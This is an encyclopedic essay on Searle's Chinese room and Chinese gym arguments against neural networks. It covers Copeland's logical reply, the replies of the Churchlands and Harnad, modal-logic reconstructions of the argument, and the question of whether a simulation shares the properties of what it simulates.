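# Copeland's "The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym" and Searle's argument against neural networks

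## Searle's two arguments against neural networks

The Chinese gym is a thought experiment about whether a neural network could understand a language. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, the philosopher John Searle (1990) imagined a hall full of people who act out a network that answers questions in Chinese, although none of them knows the language. He concluded that the network would not understand Chinese either. In *The curious case of the Chinese gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland (1993) replied that Searle's conclusion does not follow from his premise, whether or not networks can understand anything.

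Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts human beings as biological machines, and he leaves open whether silicon chips or vacuum tubes might one day think too. He denies only that anything thinks just because it carries out the right computations. The question about networks is therefore whether one could understand Chinese just by carrying out the right computations. Searle's answer extends an argument he had already made about ordinary computer programs.

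### The Chinese room and strong AI

Searle devised that earlier argument, the Chinese room, in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he was responding to the claim that programs such as those of the Yale researcher Roger Schank literally understood language.

In the 1990 version, Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shape. One might tell him to put a certain squiggle from the first basket next to a certain squiggle from the second. People outside who read Chinese pass in bunches of symbols, and he follows the rules to pass other bunches out. The rule book is the program, Searle is the computer, the bunches passed in are questions, and the bunches he passes out are answers. With a good enough rule book, his answers would be indistinguishable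 from a native speaker's. If asked his favourite colour, he might pass out the symbols for "blue" without knowing that the question was about colour.

Searle still understands no Chinese, and nothing in the room could teach him any. Yet he is doing what a computer does when it runs the program. He argues that if running the program is not enough by itself to make him understand Chinese, it is not enough by itself to make any other digital computer understand it.

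Searle uses the term "strong AI" for the view he attacks, that running the right program, with the right inputs and outputs, is enough by itself for having a mind. He contrasts it with weak AI, the more modest view that computer models of the mind are aids to study, like computer models of the weather. Defenders of strong AI hold that a computer running the right program must be thinking, not just that it might be, because they believe thinking is nothing more than the manipulation of formal symbols.

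Searle also put his case as a short deduction from three premises, which he called axioms:

- Axiom 1: computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
- Axiom 2: human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
- Axiom 3: syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
- Conclusion 1: programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

"Syntactic" means that the rules respond only to the shapes of symbols, not to what they mean. It also means that the hardware is irrelevant. Searle says a computer could in principle be made out of old beer cans, wires and windmills. "Semantics" is meaning, which is what makes a thought about the last election be about that election. The Chinese room supports Axiom 3, since the man in it has all the syntax and, Searle says, none of the semantics. Searle adds that nothing in the shuffling of the symbols settles which reading of them is correct.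 Out of boredom, the man might decide to read them as chess moves, while a woman looking in through the window might read them as stock-market predictions.

### How a connectionist network works

Connectionism is the approach that models thinking with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, which people now usually call neural networks. Copeland introduces them with a single unit and three neighbours. Call the unit A and the neighbours B, C and D, each of which is either on or off. The connections from B, C and D to A have weights of 1, 2 and 3, so C counts twice as much for A as B does, and D three times as much. When all three neighbours are on, the total input to A is

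1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

A connection with a positive weight is excitatory and one with a negative weight is inhibitory. If the weight of C's connection becomes −2, the same three active neighbours give

1 − 2 + 3 = 2.

A turns on when its total input reaches its threshold. If the threshold is 3, A turns on when the total is 6 and stays off when the total is 2.

A whole network consists of a great many such units, arranged in layers. An operator fixes the units of the input layer in some pattern of ons and offs. The remaining units then switch one another on and off until the activity settles down, and the operator reads the result from the output layer. In one well-known experiment of the 1980s, the input pattern encoded the root form of an English verb and the output pattern encoded its past tense. (Many networks are less simple than this. Their units can take any level of activity between 0 and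 1, or turn on only with a certain probability, which helps to shake the network out of a poor answer.)

During training, a trainer, usually a computer, compares the network's output for sample inputs with the desired output and changes the weights slightly. The changes make a unit that wrongly stayed off more likely to turn on, and one that wrongly turned on more likely to stay off. After as many as several hundred passes through the sample, a single set of weights works for all the examples, and often for inputs outside the sample.

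### The exchange in *Scientific American*

Searle's article appeared in the January 1990 issue of *Scientific American* beside an opposing one, *Could a Machine Think?*, by Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers at the University of California, San Diego. Like Searle, Churchland and Churchland (1990) did not think that the Chinese room understands Chinese, and they doubted that traditional programs would ever produce a thinking machine. But their doubts came from the performance of those programs, which needed far more time than a brain does for tasks such as recognising objects.

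The Churchlands allowed that Axiom 3 might be true, but said Searle could not claim to know it. Since Conclusion 1 depends mostly on this axiom, they argued, assuming it begs the question. Their parody of his argument starts from the premises that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it. It concludes that electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it. This conclusion is false, because light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man who pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room seems to confirm the premise about forces, because the room stays dark, but he is moving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, for anyone to see the waves it produces.

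Searle answered that the two cases differ because physics explains electromagnetic radiation causally, whereas formal symbols have no causal powers of their own beyond bringing about the next step of a running program. A real computer does have physical powers, as his own did when it gave off heat and hummed, and he granted that it is logically possible for one to give off consciousness too. But this does not help defenders of strong AI, because they hold that the hardware does not matter. Searle's reply is a fair answer to the parody, but it gives less support to Axiom 3 itself, which he regarded as a logical truth and for which he admitted he had argued little.

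The Churchlands gave a separate defence of neural networks. A network takes in a vector, an ordered list of numbers giving the activity of each input unit, and transforms it into an output vector. Searle had directed the Chinese room at machines that apply rules to symbols, which is not a network's basic way of operating. The Churchlands concluded that vector transformers are "not threatened by his Chinese room argument even if it were sound".

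### The gym and the serial machine

Searle thought they were wrong about this and gave two arguments within a few paragraphs of each other. The arguments have different premises, so they are best treated separately.

1. The gym argument. In place of the room, imagine a gym: "a hall containing many monolingual, English-speaking men". They carry out the same operations as the nodes and synapses of a connectionist network, and the outcome is the same as if one man were manipulating symbols by a rule book. None of them speaks any Chinese, and Searle sees "no way for the system as a whole to learn the meanings" of Chinese words. Yet with suitable adjustments the system could answer Chinese questions correctly.

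2. The serial argument. Parallel systems, which do many things at once, and serial systems, which go one step at a time, are computationally equivalent: "any computation that can be done in parallel can be done in serial". The man in the Chinese room is computationally equivalent to both. So if he does not understand Chinese "solely by virtue of doing the computations", these systems do not understand it on that basis either.

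The unit with three neighbours illustrates the serial argument. One man with a pencil can look up which of B, C and D are on, add the weights, compare the total with the threshold and note whether A should be on. After doing the same for every other unit, he replaces the old pattern of activity with the new one and starts again. This was close to ordinary practice in 1990, when, as Searle points out, parallel machines were rare and researchers mostly ran their connectionist programs on serial computers. Copeland observes that the serial argument can be made without the gym.

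Because of the words "solely by virtue of doing the computations", the serial argument could not rule out a network that understands Chinese for some further reason, such as the physical powers of its material. Searle thinks that a brain, though it can be described as a computer, produces understanding through its particular biochemistry. His wording of the gym argument contains no such limit, which makes his position less clear. The Churchlands had suggested that a sufficiently large gym, faithfully modelled on a human brain, might well think. Searle granted that mental features could emerge from the size and complexity of such a system, and objected only that this "has nothing to do with computation". Either his remark that the system cannot learn Chinese means that it cannot do so by computing alone, or he takes the remark back two paragraphs later. Copeland reads the arguments more broadly,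 and thinks that either of them, if it worked, would refute not just strong AI but the general claim that some connectionist network is capable of thought.

Searle does not say how the men in the gym would act as nodes and synapses, but Copeland supplies a method. The players hand each other plastic tokens, green for excitation and red for inhibition, and the number of tokens passed represents the weight of the connection. Each player has a list of whom to give tokens to and how many. In the small example, B would hand A one green token, C two and D three. A counts six, which is above his threshold of 3, so he passes out tokens according to his own list. If C hands over two red tokens instead, A has four green and two red, a balance of 2, and he does nothing. To train the gym, a trainer shouts instructions and the players alter their lists. The lists contain only names and numbers, so a player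 could follow his own perfectly for years without learning any Chinese.

Churchland and Churchland assigned one person to each neuron and a child to run along each connection. They calculated that a gym on the scale of the human brain would require at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, more than 10,000 times the population of Earth.

Before Searle, other writers had imagined crowds of people acting as the parts of a machine. In *The Game* (1961), by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 young mathematicians pass binary numbers around a stadium for hours. The next day they learn that they were acting as the parts of a digital computer and had translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. In 1974 Lawrence Davis described a robot run by people in offices with telephones; on some theories, the robot would feel real pain. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block imagined a billion citizens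 of China with two-way radios, each carrying out one entry in a table describing a person's mental workings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers call this case the "Chinese gym". But Block was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, and he mainly doubted that such a system would be conscious, in the sense of feeling anything.

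Searle intends his Chinese gym as an argument against neural networks, and Copeland separates the two inferences it requires. The first is that because no individual player understands Chinese, the gym as a whole does not. The second is that because the gym does not understand Chinese, the neural network it simulates does not either.

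## From the players to the whole gym

Copeland accepts the premise of the first inference, that no individual player understands Chinese, but he denies that it follows that the gym as a whole does not understand Chinese. He makes the same objection to the original Chinese room, where the step from the part to the whole is easier to miss because the story has only one person.

### The cleaner and the company

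In the Chinese room argument, Searle concludes that because working through the program does not enable the man to understand Chinese, it does not enable the system to understand Chinese either. The system is the man together with the rule book and the baskets of symbols. Copeland compares this to the invalid argument that because a cleaner called Bill has never sold pyjamas to Korea, the company he works for has never done so either. In a 2002 version, the man in the room has no taxable assets in Japan, but it does not follow that the organisation he belongs to has none.

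In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, the computer scientist Robert Damper (2004) objected that the second comparison is poor because company law creates organisations to act on behalf of individuals, and nothing like that connects the man to the room. He is right about the difference, but it does not help Searle. Copeland needs the company example only to show that an argument of this form can have a true premise and a false conclusion. If understanding differs from selling pyjamas in a way that justifies the inference, Searle has to state that difference as a premise.

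Copeland's objection, which he calls the logical reply, is easy to confuse with the systems reply, the claim that the whole system understands Chinese although the man does not. Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply simply assume this, and Copeland agrees. In the logical reply, Copeland makes no claim about whether the system understands. He described the reply in 2002 as "a point about entailment". He even thinks Searle's conclusion is true of SAM, the story-reading program by Schank that Searle first had in mind.

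Damper doubts that the distinction helps Copeland much. He argues that if the systems reply claims only that understanding could reside in the whole system, it already includes the logical reply. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Copeland among the defenders of the systems reply.) But even this weaker claim is more than Copeland needs. Someone might believe, on biological grounds, that no hall full of people could understand Chinese, and still see that the players' ignorance does not prove it.

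### Three players as threshold units

The following invented example comes from neither Searle nor Copeland. Three players act as threshold units. Two inputs, X and Y, are each either on or off.

- The OR player gives each input a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 1.
- The AND player gives each input a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 2.
- The output player gives the OR player a weight of 1 and the AND player a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 1.

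In Copeland's version of the gym, the OR player would hand the output player one green token when he is on, and the AND player would hand him one red one. The four possible inputs give these results:

| X | Y | OR player | AND player | Output player's total | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | off | off | 0 | off |
| on | off | on | off | 1 | on |
| off | on | on | off | 1 | on |
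| on | on | on | on | 1 − 1 = 0 | off |

The output is on when exactly one of the inputs is on. No single threshold unit connected to X and Y can compute this, whatever its weights. Suppose the weights are a and b and the threshold is t. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off and the total is 0, so t must be greater than 0. It must turn on for X alone and for Y alone, so a and b must each be at least t. When both inputs are on, the total is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the unit turns on when it should stay off.

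So no player, in doing his own job, works out whether exactly one input is on, but the three of them together do. This counterexample shows that the inference from "no member does this" to "the group does not do this" is invalid. It gives no reason to think that a gym could understand Chinese. Computing a function is not the same as understanding, and Searle already grants that the gym could give correct answers that none of its players could give.

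### Neurons and crowds

Churchland and Churchland gave an example about understanding itself: "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does". Searle could hardly disagree, because he holds that neurons firing together cause thoughts, and he once wrote that he saw nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English. He therefore cannot rely on a general rule that a whole lacks whatever its parts lack.

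He might answer that a player could understand a language and a neuron could not, so it matters more when the players find no Chinese in what they are doing. In 1984 the philosopher David Cole described a case without this difference, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and fully aware of receiving neurotransmitters and releasing them to its neighbours. These neurons would find it implausible that their joint activity produced a mind that understood English. Even if they thought only in Chinese, they might still together produce Cole, who understands English and no Chinese. The case does not make the gym any more likely to understand Chinese, since Cole's neurons still have whatever biological powers Searle thinks are needed. But it does suggest that even conscious parts are poor judges of what the whole understands.

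The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose sided with Searle in 2002, imagining a gym the size of India in which Indians do the processing. He found it very implausible that "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" could arise from a person carrying out the steps without affecting that person's own consciousness. Penrose has separate reasons, drawn from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, for denying that computation can account for consciousness. But his appeal to implausibility is a weak defence of the step from players to gym, because the same reasoning applied to Cole's neurons would lead to a false conclusion.

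The inventor Ray Kurzweil, also writing in 2002, thought that a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain would know Chinese, and that nobody could rule out that the whole crowd was conscious. He pointed out that a brain works by manipulating things that have no meaning in themselves, such as neurotransmitter concentrations, so Searle's reasoning would also show that brains understand nothing. This is a good objection to Searle's inference, but it does not establish that the crowd knows Chinese. For that, Kurzweil relies on the view that a system that appears able to understand Chinese must really understand it, which Searle denies.

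### The memorised rule book

To extend his argument from the man in the room to the whole system, Searle imagines that the man memorises the rule book and the contents of the baskets, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. Searle argues that everything in the system is then in the man, and because the man does not understand Chinese, neither does the system.

Copeland agrees that this version of the argument is valid, but only because it includes two further premises. The first is that the system is now part of the man. The second, which he calls the Part-Of principle, is that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. Searle gives no reason to believe this principle, and Copeland has a counterexample.

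Some AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex that has capacity to spare. They damage no tissue and leave his own abilities unimpaired. The program proves theorems of tense logic, which deals with statements about the past and the future. The researchers enter formulae at a keyboard, and the results appear on a screen. The captive stares at the results without comprehension, and he cannot prove the theorems even though a part of him can.

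Damper dismissed a version of this story as wildly imaginative and totally implausible. But memorising a program that can pass for a Chinese speaker is also wildly imaginative and implausible, and if Searle's principle has to hold in imaginary cases, it is fair to test it with them. In 2002 Copeland also offered a more ordinary comparison, pointing to modules in our brains that solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, which most cricketers could not do on paper.

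Searle might insist that the captive can prove the theorems, since a part of him can. But then Searle would have to disregard the captive's denial that he can prove them. The man who has memorised the rule book also denies that he understands, and Searle treats that denial as decisive. Damper is not sure it is. As a child he learned his multiplication tables by rote, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt he understood multiplication. He admits that a child with a teacher differs from a man who does not know he is answering questions.

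Searle could instead apply the principle only to understanding. Copeland thinks this is unpromising, because the principle fails whenever a subsystem of a person can do something and its output passes directly into the outside world. He imagines the researchers inducing the captive's liver to emulate a brain. Searle would presumably object that emulating a brain is not enough for understanding, and a critic who assumed otherwise would beg the question against him.

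A small change to the case avoids this. Suppose surgeons keep a Chinese speaker's living brain in the man's abdomen and connect it to its own keyboard. Searle holds that brains understand through their biochemistry, so he would have to agree that something inside the man understands Chinese even though the man does not. The restricted principle is then also false, at least if anything inside the man is part of him, as Searle's argument seems to require.

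Searle could narrow the principle again and hold only that a person's own rule-following can never produce an understanding which that person lacks. The surgeons' case is not a counterexample to this version. But this version is very nearly the conclusion he is trying to prove, and Cole and Block both reject it. They think the man who memorised the program would be more like a case of multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad regards such replies as ad hoc and thinks the outdoor version decisive against the systems reply. Yet he concedes, in a passage Damper quotes, that these replies "show only that the CRA [Chinese room argument] is not a proof", which is all that Copeland's logical reply requires.

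Memorisation helps Searle even less with the gym. Each player can memorise his own list, but he is still part of the gym and does not contain it. The Part-Of principle supports inferences from what a person cannot do to what his parts cannot do, so it has no bearing on an inference from the players to the group they belong to. Searle could have one man memorise every list and do all the work in his head, but this would be the Chinese room again and would still need the Part-Of principle. Searle would also need a reason to think that what is true of this man is true of a hall full of people.

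### Syntax and the system as a whole

Searle's best defence is that he never meant to infer anything from the players. He says that none of them speaks Chinese and that the whole system could never learn what Chinese words mean. The second claim may be a separate premise rather than a conclusion from the first. His reply to the systems reply in the same article supports this reading, because he argues there that shuffling symbols gives the room no more access to their meanings than it gives the man.

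On this reading, the argument is roughly as follows. All that happens in the gym is the manipulation of formal elements. By Axiom 3, syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Therefore, nothing that happens in the gym is sufficient for the gym to understand Chinese. The argument contains no part-to-whole inference, so the logical reply does not apply to it.

But the gym now adds no support to Searle's argument. Axiom 3 would yield the same result for a silicon chip or a set of water pipes, so the players' ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant. Searle also cannot use the gym as evidence for the axiom. The story shows only that the players do not understand Chinese, and to conclude that the whole system does not understand it either, he would need the inference he has just given up.

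Searle's argument then depends on whether Axiom 3 has independent support. The Churchlands estimate that this axiom carries 90 percent of the weight of his conclusion, and they charge that it begs the question. The research programme he attacks assumes that the right structure of syntactic activity, properly connected to inputs and outputs, can produce the cognitive states found in people. Someone testing that assumption can't be expected to accept its denial as an axiom. The Churchlands add that people have often failed to imagine truths of this kind. In the 18th century, for example, Bishop Berkeley found it unintelligible that compression waves in the air could by themselves constitute sound.

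Searle calls the axiom a logical truth because, he says, anyone who tries to imagine the opposite will run into inconsistencies. He supports this with his remark about reading the symbols as chess moves, which is meant to show that if Chinese thinking really were going on in the room, nothing in the symbols would make it Chinese.

This shows that shapes alone do not settle what they mean, but it is less clear that it exposes a contradiction in the opposite view. An onlooker could also assign chess moves to the firings of a Chinese speaker's neurons without changing what her thoughts are about. Searle would reply that her brain has causal powers that fix the meaning and that formal symbols have none, but that is a claim about how meaning arises, and it does not follow from the definitions of the words. He says that at one level the axiom is true by definition, because formal elements have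 no intrinsic meaning and mental contents do. Such a definition can establish that syntax and semantics differ, but not whether enough syntax could give rise to semantics, which was the question in dispute.

### Possible worlds

Several later authors rewrote the Chinese room argument in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, to find out exactly where it might fail. In 2006 Damper fitted it to a schema that Roy Sorensen had devised for thought experiments intended to refute a theory. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, set out the result, which in words is approximately this:

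1. Strong AI is true.
2. If strong AI is true, a certain claim about implementing the Chinese program is necessarily true.
3. If that claim were true and Searle worked through the program by hand, he would understand Chinese.
4. It is impossible for Searle to understand Chinese (by this means, presumably, since he could always take lessons).
5. It is possible for Searle to work through the program by hand.

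The five statements are supposed to be inconsistent, so anyone who accepts the last four must give up strong AI. Those who disagree with Searle must reject one of those four, and the schema groups them by which one they reject. Copeland's objection seems to belong at statement 3. Defenders of strong AI must say that whatever runs the program understands Chinese, but it is a further claim that Searle, rather than the system he is working in, is what runs it.

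Mulder and Muller found a different fault: the five statements are not inconsistent as they stand. They use the philosopher David Lewis's account of "if … would" statements, on which such a statement is automatically true when its "if" clause is true in no possible world sufficiently similar to our own. Statement 3 could be true in this empty way, and then nothing follows about Searle's understanding anything. They repair the schema by adding the premise that if the "if" clause is possible, then so is what would follow from it. Adding this premise makes the set inconsistent but gives no new reason to believe statement 3.

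Shaffer (2009) reconstructs the argument differently in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*. His first six premises describe the room. The seventh is that if the situation they describe is possible, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content, and the eighth is that the situation is possible. He finds two versions of the systems reply in the literature. In one, the man understands Chinese in some sense, so the description of the room is inconsistent. In the other, the room understands Chinese and the man does not. Shaffer thinks both beg the question, because their defenders simply assert that someone or something in the story understands, on the ground that its formal operations match those of a Chinese speaker.

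His own version requires less of a defender of strong AI, who need only say that syntax could be sufficient for semantics, not that the room or the man understands Chinese. He describes a possible world, a complete way things might have been, which is like ours except that meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax, much as liquidity emerges in the actual world. He argues that nothing in Searle's story rules out such a world, and that the seventh premise is therefore false.

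Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misread how strong the seventh premise is. "Syntax is not sufficient for semantics" means that semantics does not always come with syntax, not that it never does. Being a bird is not sufficient for being able to fly, because penguins cannot, and this remains true even though sparrows can. Searle needs only one possible case of syntax without semantics, so a world in which the two go together does not count against him.

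Shuyi Feng (2020), in *On a Modal Version of the Chinese Room Argument*, agreed with Nute about what the premise means but thought that neither Nute nor Shaffer had shown whether it is true. Shaffer's imagined world could still undermine the premise if syntax were necessarily sufficient for semantics in that world. In the standard modal system S5, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so syntax would then be sufficient in every world, including Searle's. But Shaffer only supposes that there is such a world, and we can suppose something without its being possible. We can suppose that Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true or that it is false, although one of these is impossible. Feng argues that, on Shaffer's own assumptions, Shaffer would need evidence that syntax is sufficient for semantics to show that his world is possible, and with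 that evidence he would not need the imaginary world.

Searle has less to prove on Nute's reading than on Shaffer's, because one case would be enough. The gym would be such a case if it performed all the right operations as a whole and still understood no Chinese. But Searle has described only a gym in which none of the players understands Chinese. To use it as the case he needs, he would have to infer from this that the gym as a whole doesn't understand Chinese either.

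## From the gym to the network it simulates

Copeland expects many people to believe that the gym as a whole understands no Chinese, even if they reject Searle's reason for saying so, because a crowd swapping plastic tokens is unlikely to understand anything. But even if they are right, Searle needs a further step, because his conclusion is about the network and the gym only simulates it.

### Simulated digestion

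Searle himself often warned against confusing a simulation with the thing it simulates. A model keeps some features of its subject and leaves out the rest. He pointed out that nobody could digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion, or drive a car on a computer simulation of burning petrol, and that nobody would expect to get wet in a pool full of Ping-Pong-ball models of water molecules.

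From such examples Copeland extracts a general form of argument that Searle rejects:

1. S simulates X.
2. X can do a certain thing.
3. Therefore S can do it.

If S is the digestion program and X is a stomach, both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the form is invalid.

To contrapose an argument, one swaps the conclusion with one of the premises and negates both. Doing this with lines 2 and 3 gives:

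1. S simulates X.
2. S cannot do a certain thing.
3. Therefore X cannot do it.

The new form is invalid too, because the two forms have the same counterexamples. A counterexample to either is a case in which S simulates X and X can do something that S cannot. The digestion program, for example, cannot digest pizza, but the stomach it simulates can.

The second step of the gym argument has this contraposed form. The gym simulates the network and cannot understand Chinese, so the network cannot understand Chinese either. Copeland finds the same step in the serial argument. Given unlimited time and memory, an ordinary computer can simulate the network, which Copeland takes to be Searle's point about equivalence. The man in the Chinese room can simulate the computer, so he can simulate the network. He does not understand Chinese, and therefore the network does not. This argument also makes the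 mistake of inferring from a part, the man, to the whole simulation, but without that mistake it would still need the step from simulation to network. Both of Searle's arguments against networks therefore depend on a form of argument that Searle himself rejects.

The original Chinese room argument doesn't need to move from a simulation to the thing simulated, because the man following the rule book is himself a symbol manipulator. In Copeland's view, the problem arises when Searle extends the argument to networks, which need not work by manipulating symbols.

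### Same answers, different process

Searle might reply that computation is a special case because any suitable material can run a program, whereas digestion requires particular chemicals. But this helps him only if the gym really carries out the network's computation, and a simulation can give all the right answers without carrying out that computation.

The three players in the earlier example together turn the output on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A clerk with a card listing the four possible inputs and their outputs would compute the same function, meaning the same pairing of inputs with outputs, but nothing he did would correspond to the work of the OR player or the AND player. If a mental property depended on how the players interact, the clerk's lack of it would be no evidence that the players lacked it.

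Churchland and Churchland observe that machines with different architectures and programs can compute the same function. They agree with Searle that the right answers do not guarantee understanding, and that what happens inside the machine matters. This weakens Searle's serial argument, which he supports by saying that a serial machine can compute any function that a parallel one can. That equivalence guarantees only the same outputs, so someone who thinks a network understands because of its internal process can accept it and still reject Searle's conclusion.

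Copeland places simulations on a scale from poor to exact. If thinking is a computational process, a sufficiently exact simulation of it also thinks, because an exact simulation of a computational process is that process. A poorer simulation may not think. (Some writers call exact simulation "emulation".) Copeland accepts that if a computational device understands Chinese, so does an exact simulation of it, and that if the exact simulation does not, neither does the device. A simulated stomach does not digest, but it is not a counterexample, because digestion is the breaking down of food, not a computation.

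The second step of the gym argument therefore becomes valid if Searle adds the premise that the gym is a sufficiently exact simulation. Copeland sees no reason to grant him that premise.

### How large an exact gym would be

Churchland and Churchland arrived at their figure for the size of the gym by multiplying the human brain's 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by an average of 10<sup>3</sup> connections each:

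10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>14</sup>.

Nearly all the members of their gym are therefore the children who run along the connections. The world's population in 1990 was about 5.3 billion, so the gym would need the population of about 19,000 Earths. Copeland allows for a network with as many as 10<sup>15</sup> connections, ten times as many.

In Copeland's version the players hand over the tokens themselves, so it needs no children. Even so, 10<sup>11</sup> players would be 19 times the world's 1990 population, and with 10<sup>15</sup> connections, each player would have an average of 10,000 people on his list. At one handover per second, a round would take nearly three hours. A real gym might hold a thousand players. If each passed tokens to all the others, there would be about a million connections, or one for every hundred million in the Churchlands' brain.

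Copeland presents Searle with a dilemma. Any gym that could exist is too crude for us to infer anything about the network from the gym's lack of understanding. A gym that simulated the network exactly would support the inference, but it would belong to a world so unlike ours that we have little reason to trust our intuitions about it. Searle therefore cannot apply our confident judgement about the crude gym to the exact one.

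The number of people needed depends on the size of the network. Small language models can now converse in Chinese with a few billion weights. If each player handled a thousand weights, a few million people would be enough, which is the population of a large city rather than of thousands of planets. But the network in Copeland's argument is supposed to understand Chinese, not just answer in it, and someone who thinks understanding requires a network like a brain can still insist on the larger figures.

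Searle could also reply that thought experiments are allowed to idealise. He holds that a slow thinker is still a thinker, and Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, likewise treats slowness and ineptitude as practical obstacles rather than objections in principle. Defenders of strong AI also cannot easily object to the use of people as hardware, because they say that the right program is enough whatever the hardware. They are therefore committed to saying that a crowd would understand if it ran the program, even if no such crowd could ever exist. Copeland rightly points out that the properties of matter severely limit what anyone could build an artificial brain from, but defenders of strong AI are still committed to that claim about the crowd.

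So Searle may imagine an exact gym, but he still has to show that it would not understand. A physicist who imagines a surface without friction can use the laws of motion to work out what would happen on it. We have no comparable theory for a crowd of 10<sup>11</sup> people who reproduced every step of a brain's computation. Copeland has no firm intuition about it, and the Churchlands would assume that it thinks unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Copeland does use fanciful cases, such as the kidnapped man with a theorem-proving program in his cortex, but there we have to judge whether an ordinary man can prove theorems, which is much easier.

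Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism*, tried to strengthen the intuition with another gym. Messenger boys play molecules of norepinephrine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, and desks play the receptors that take it up. Wicked witches play cocaine and drive the boys away from the desks. Searle says we can make the simulation as precise as we like, and asks whether anyone would claim that the gym feels a cocaine high. In reply, Harnad called the example a red herring because nobody had proposed networks as models of how drugs act. The example also runs into Copeland's dilemma, because Searle allows unlimited precision but asks us to imagine only some boys, desks and witches in a hall.

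### The argument from sufficiency

Searle has a better argument, which does not draw conclusions about a network from a simulation of it. Let K be the computation that is supposed to give the network its understanding of Chinese.

1. If carrying out K is sufficient for understanding Chinese, then whatever carries out K understands Chinese.
2. The gym carries out K.
3. Neither the gym nor anything in it understands Chinese.
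4. Therefore carrying out K is not sufficient for understanding Chinese.

This argument is valid. The first premise only states what "sufficient" means, and the next two describe something that carries out K without understanding, which is enough to refute a claim of sufficiency. The same argument works with one man in place of the gym, and Harnad defends the Chinese room in much this way. He argues that if mental states are computational states, and the hardware makes no difference to a computational state, then every system that runs the program must understand Chinese. Searle could run it without understanding Chinese, so the theory is false.

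As with the serial argument, the conclusion allows that a network might carry out K and understand Chinese for some other reason. Searle makes this limit explicit by asking what makes two networks the same network. If it is their computational properties, the Chinese room argument applies to the networks. If it is their formal properties, regardless of what the networks are made of, he thinks the gym shows that those properties could not reproduce the causal powers of neurons. If it is physical features such as voltage levels, the claim belongs to neurobiology, not the theory of computation. He accepts that a network identical to his own brain, molecule for molecule, would duplicate a human brain.

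Searle's concession that mental features might emerge in a large enough gym makes the third premise harder to defend. In 1993 he argued that computation would not account for such features because they need causes, just as water molecules cause water to be liquid and neurons cause consciousness. But according to strong AI, the right program constitutes a mind rather than causing one.

But if a large gym might have a mind, Searle cannot also use it as a clear case of K without understanding. He could say that any mind it had would come from something physical about the crowd, not from K. He would then need either another system that carries out K without having a mind or a separate argument that computation never produces one. In 1993 he claimed more firmly that nothing in the gym could constitute or cause mental states. This would establish the third premise, but he offers it as an empirical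 judgement, with little evidence beyond the gym with the witches.

Copeland can therefore contest two premises. He can deny that nothing in the gym understands Chinese, or at least that Searle has shown this, since the players' ignorance of Chinese does not prove it. He can also deny that the gym carries out K, because a feasible gym would be too crude to do so.

### Whether the man or the gym performs the computation

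In 1991 the philosopher Jerry Fodor said that even the man in the Chinese room does not perform the computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in *Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room* that a system runs a program only if its symbols are the immediate causes of their effects, with no person in between. Searle thought this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms he had received. He took Fodor to be claiming, without argument, that the man does not carry out the program's steps precisely because he intends to.

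Fodor's condition would exclude the gym too, since a red token inhibits no one until a player counts it. But a neuron also has chemical machinery between the signals it receives and the signal it sends, so Fodor needs to explain why a person in that position disqualifies the system when the machinery does not. Harnad regards this kind of reply as special pleading, because anyone who says Searle is the wrong sort of hardware has admitted that hardware matters.

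In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) says that a physical system, whether made of people or chips, implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. For a network, separate parts of the system must correspond to the separate units and reliably affect one another as the units would, in every state the network could be in, including states that never come up. The three players meet this test if they would respond correctly to all four inputs. The clerk with the card fails because he has no parts corresponding to the OR player and the AND player. An exact gym would pass, so on this account the second premise is true of it, though it would be false of a crude gym that merely gave the same answers.

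Harnad supports the premise differently, using one man instead of a crowd. In his exchange with Searle in the early 1990s, he imagined three rooms that all answer Chinese questions as well as a native speaker. One contains a real network whose units work in parallel, another contains a computer simulating that network, and in the third, Searle carries out the simulation by hand. The computer matches the network state for state as well as in its answers, and Searle matches the computer in the same way. Harnad argues that if Searle does not understand Chinese, then neither the computer nor the network understands it by computation alone.

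This improves on the serial argument because the systems share more than a function. Someone could still hold that real parallelism is essential to a mind. Harnad admits that his argument cannot exclude this view, but thinks it arbitrary without some independent reason. Churchland and Churchland list advantages of parallel machines, such as speed and resistance to damage, but these concern performance and do not provide such a reason. Chalmers (1992) notes in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* that researchers usually run connectionist models as programs on ordinary computers, and that this does not make the models any less connectionist.

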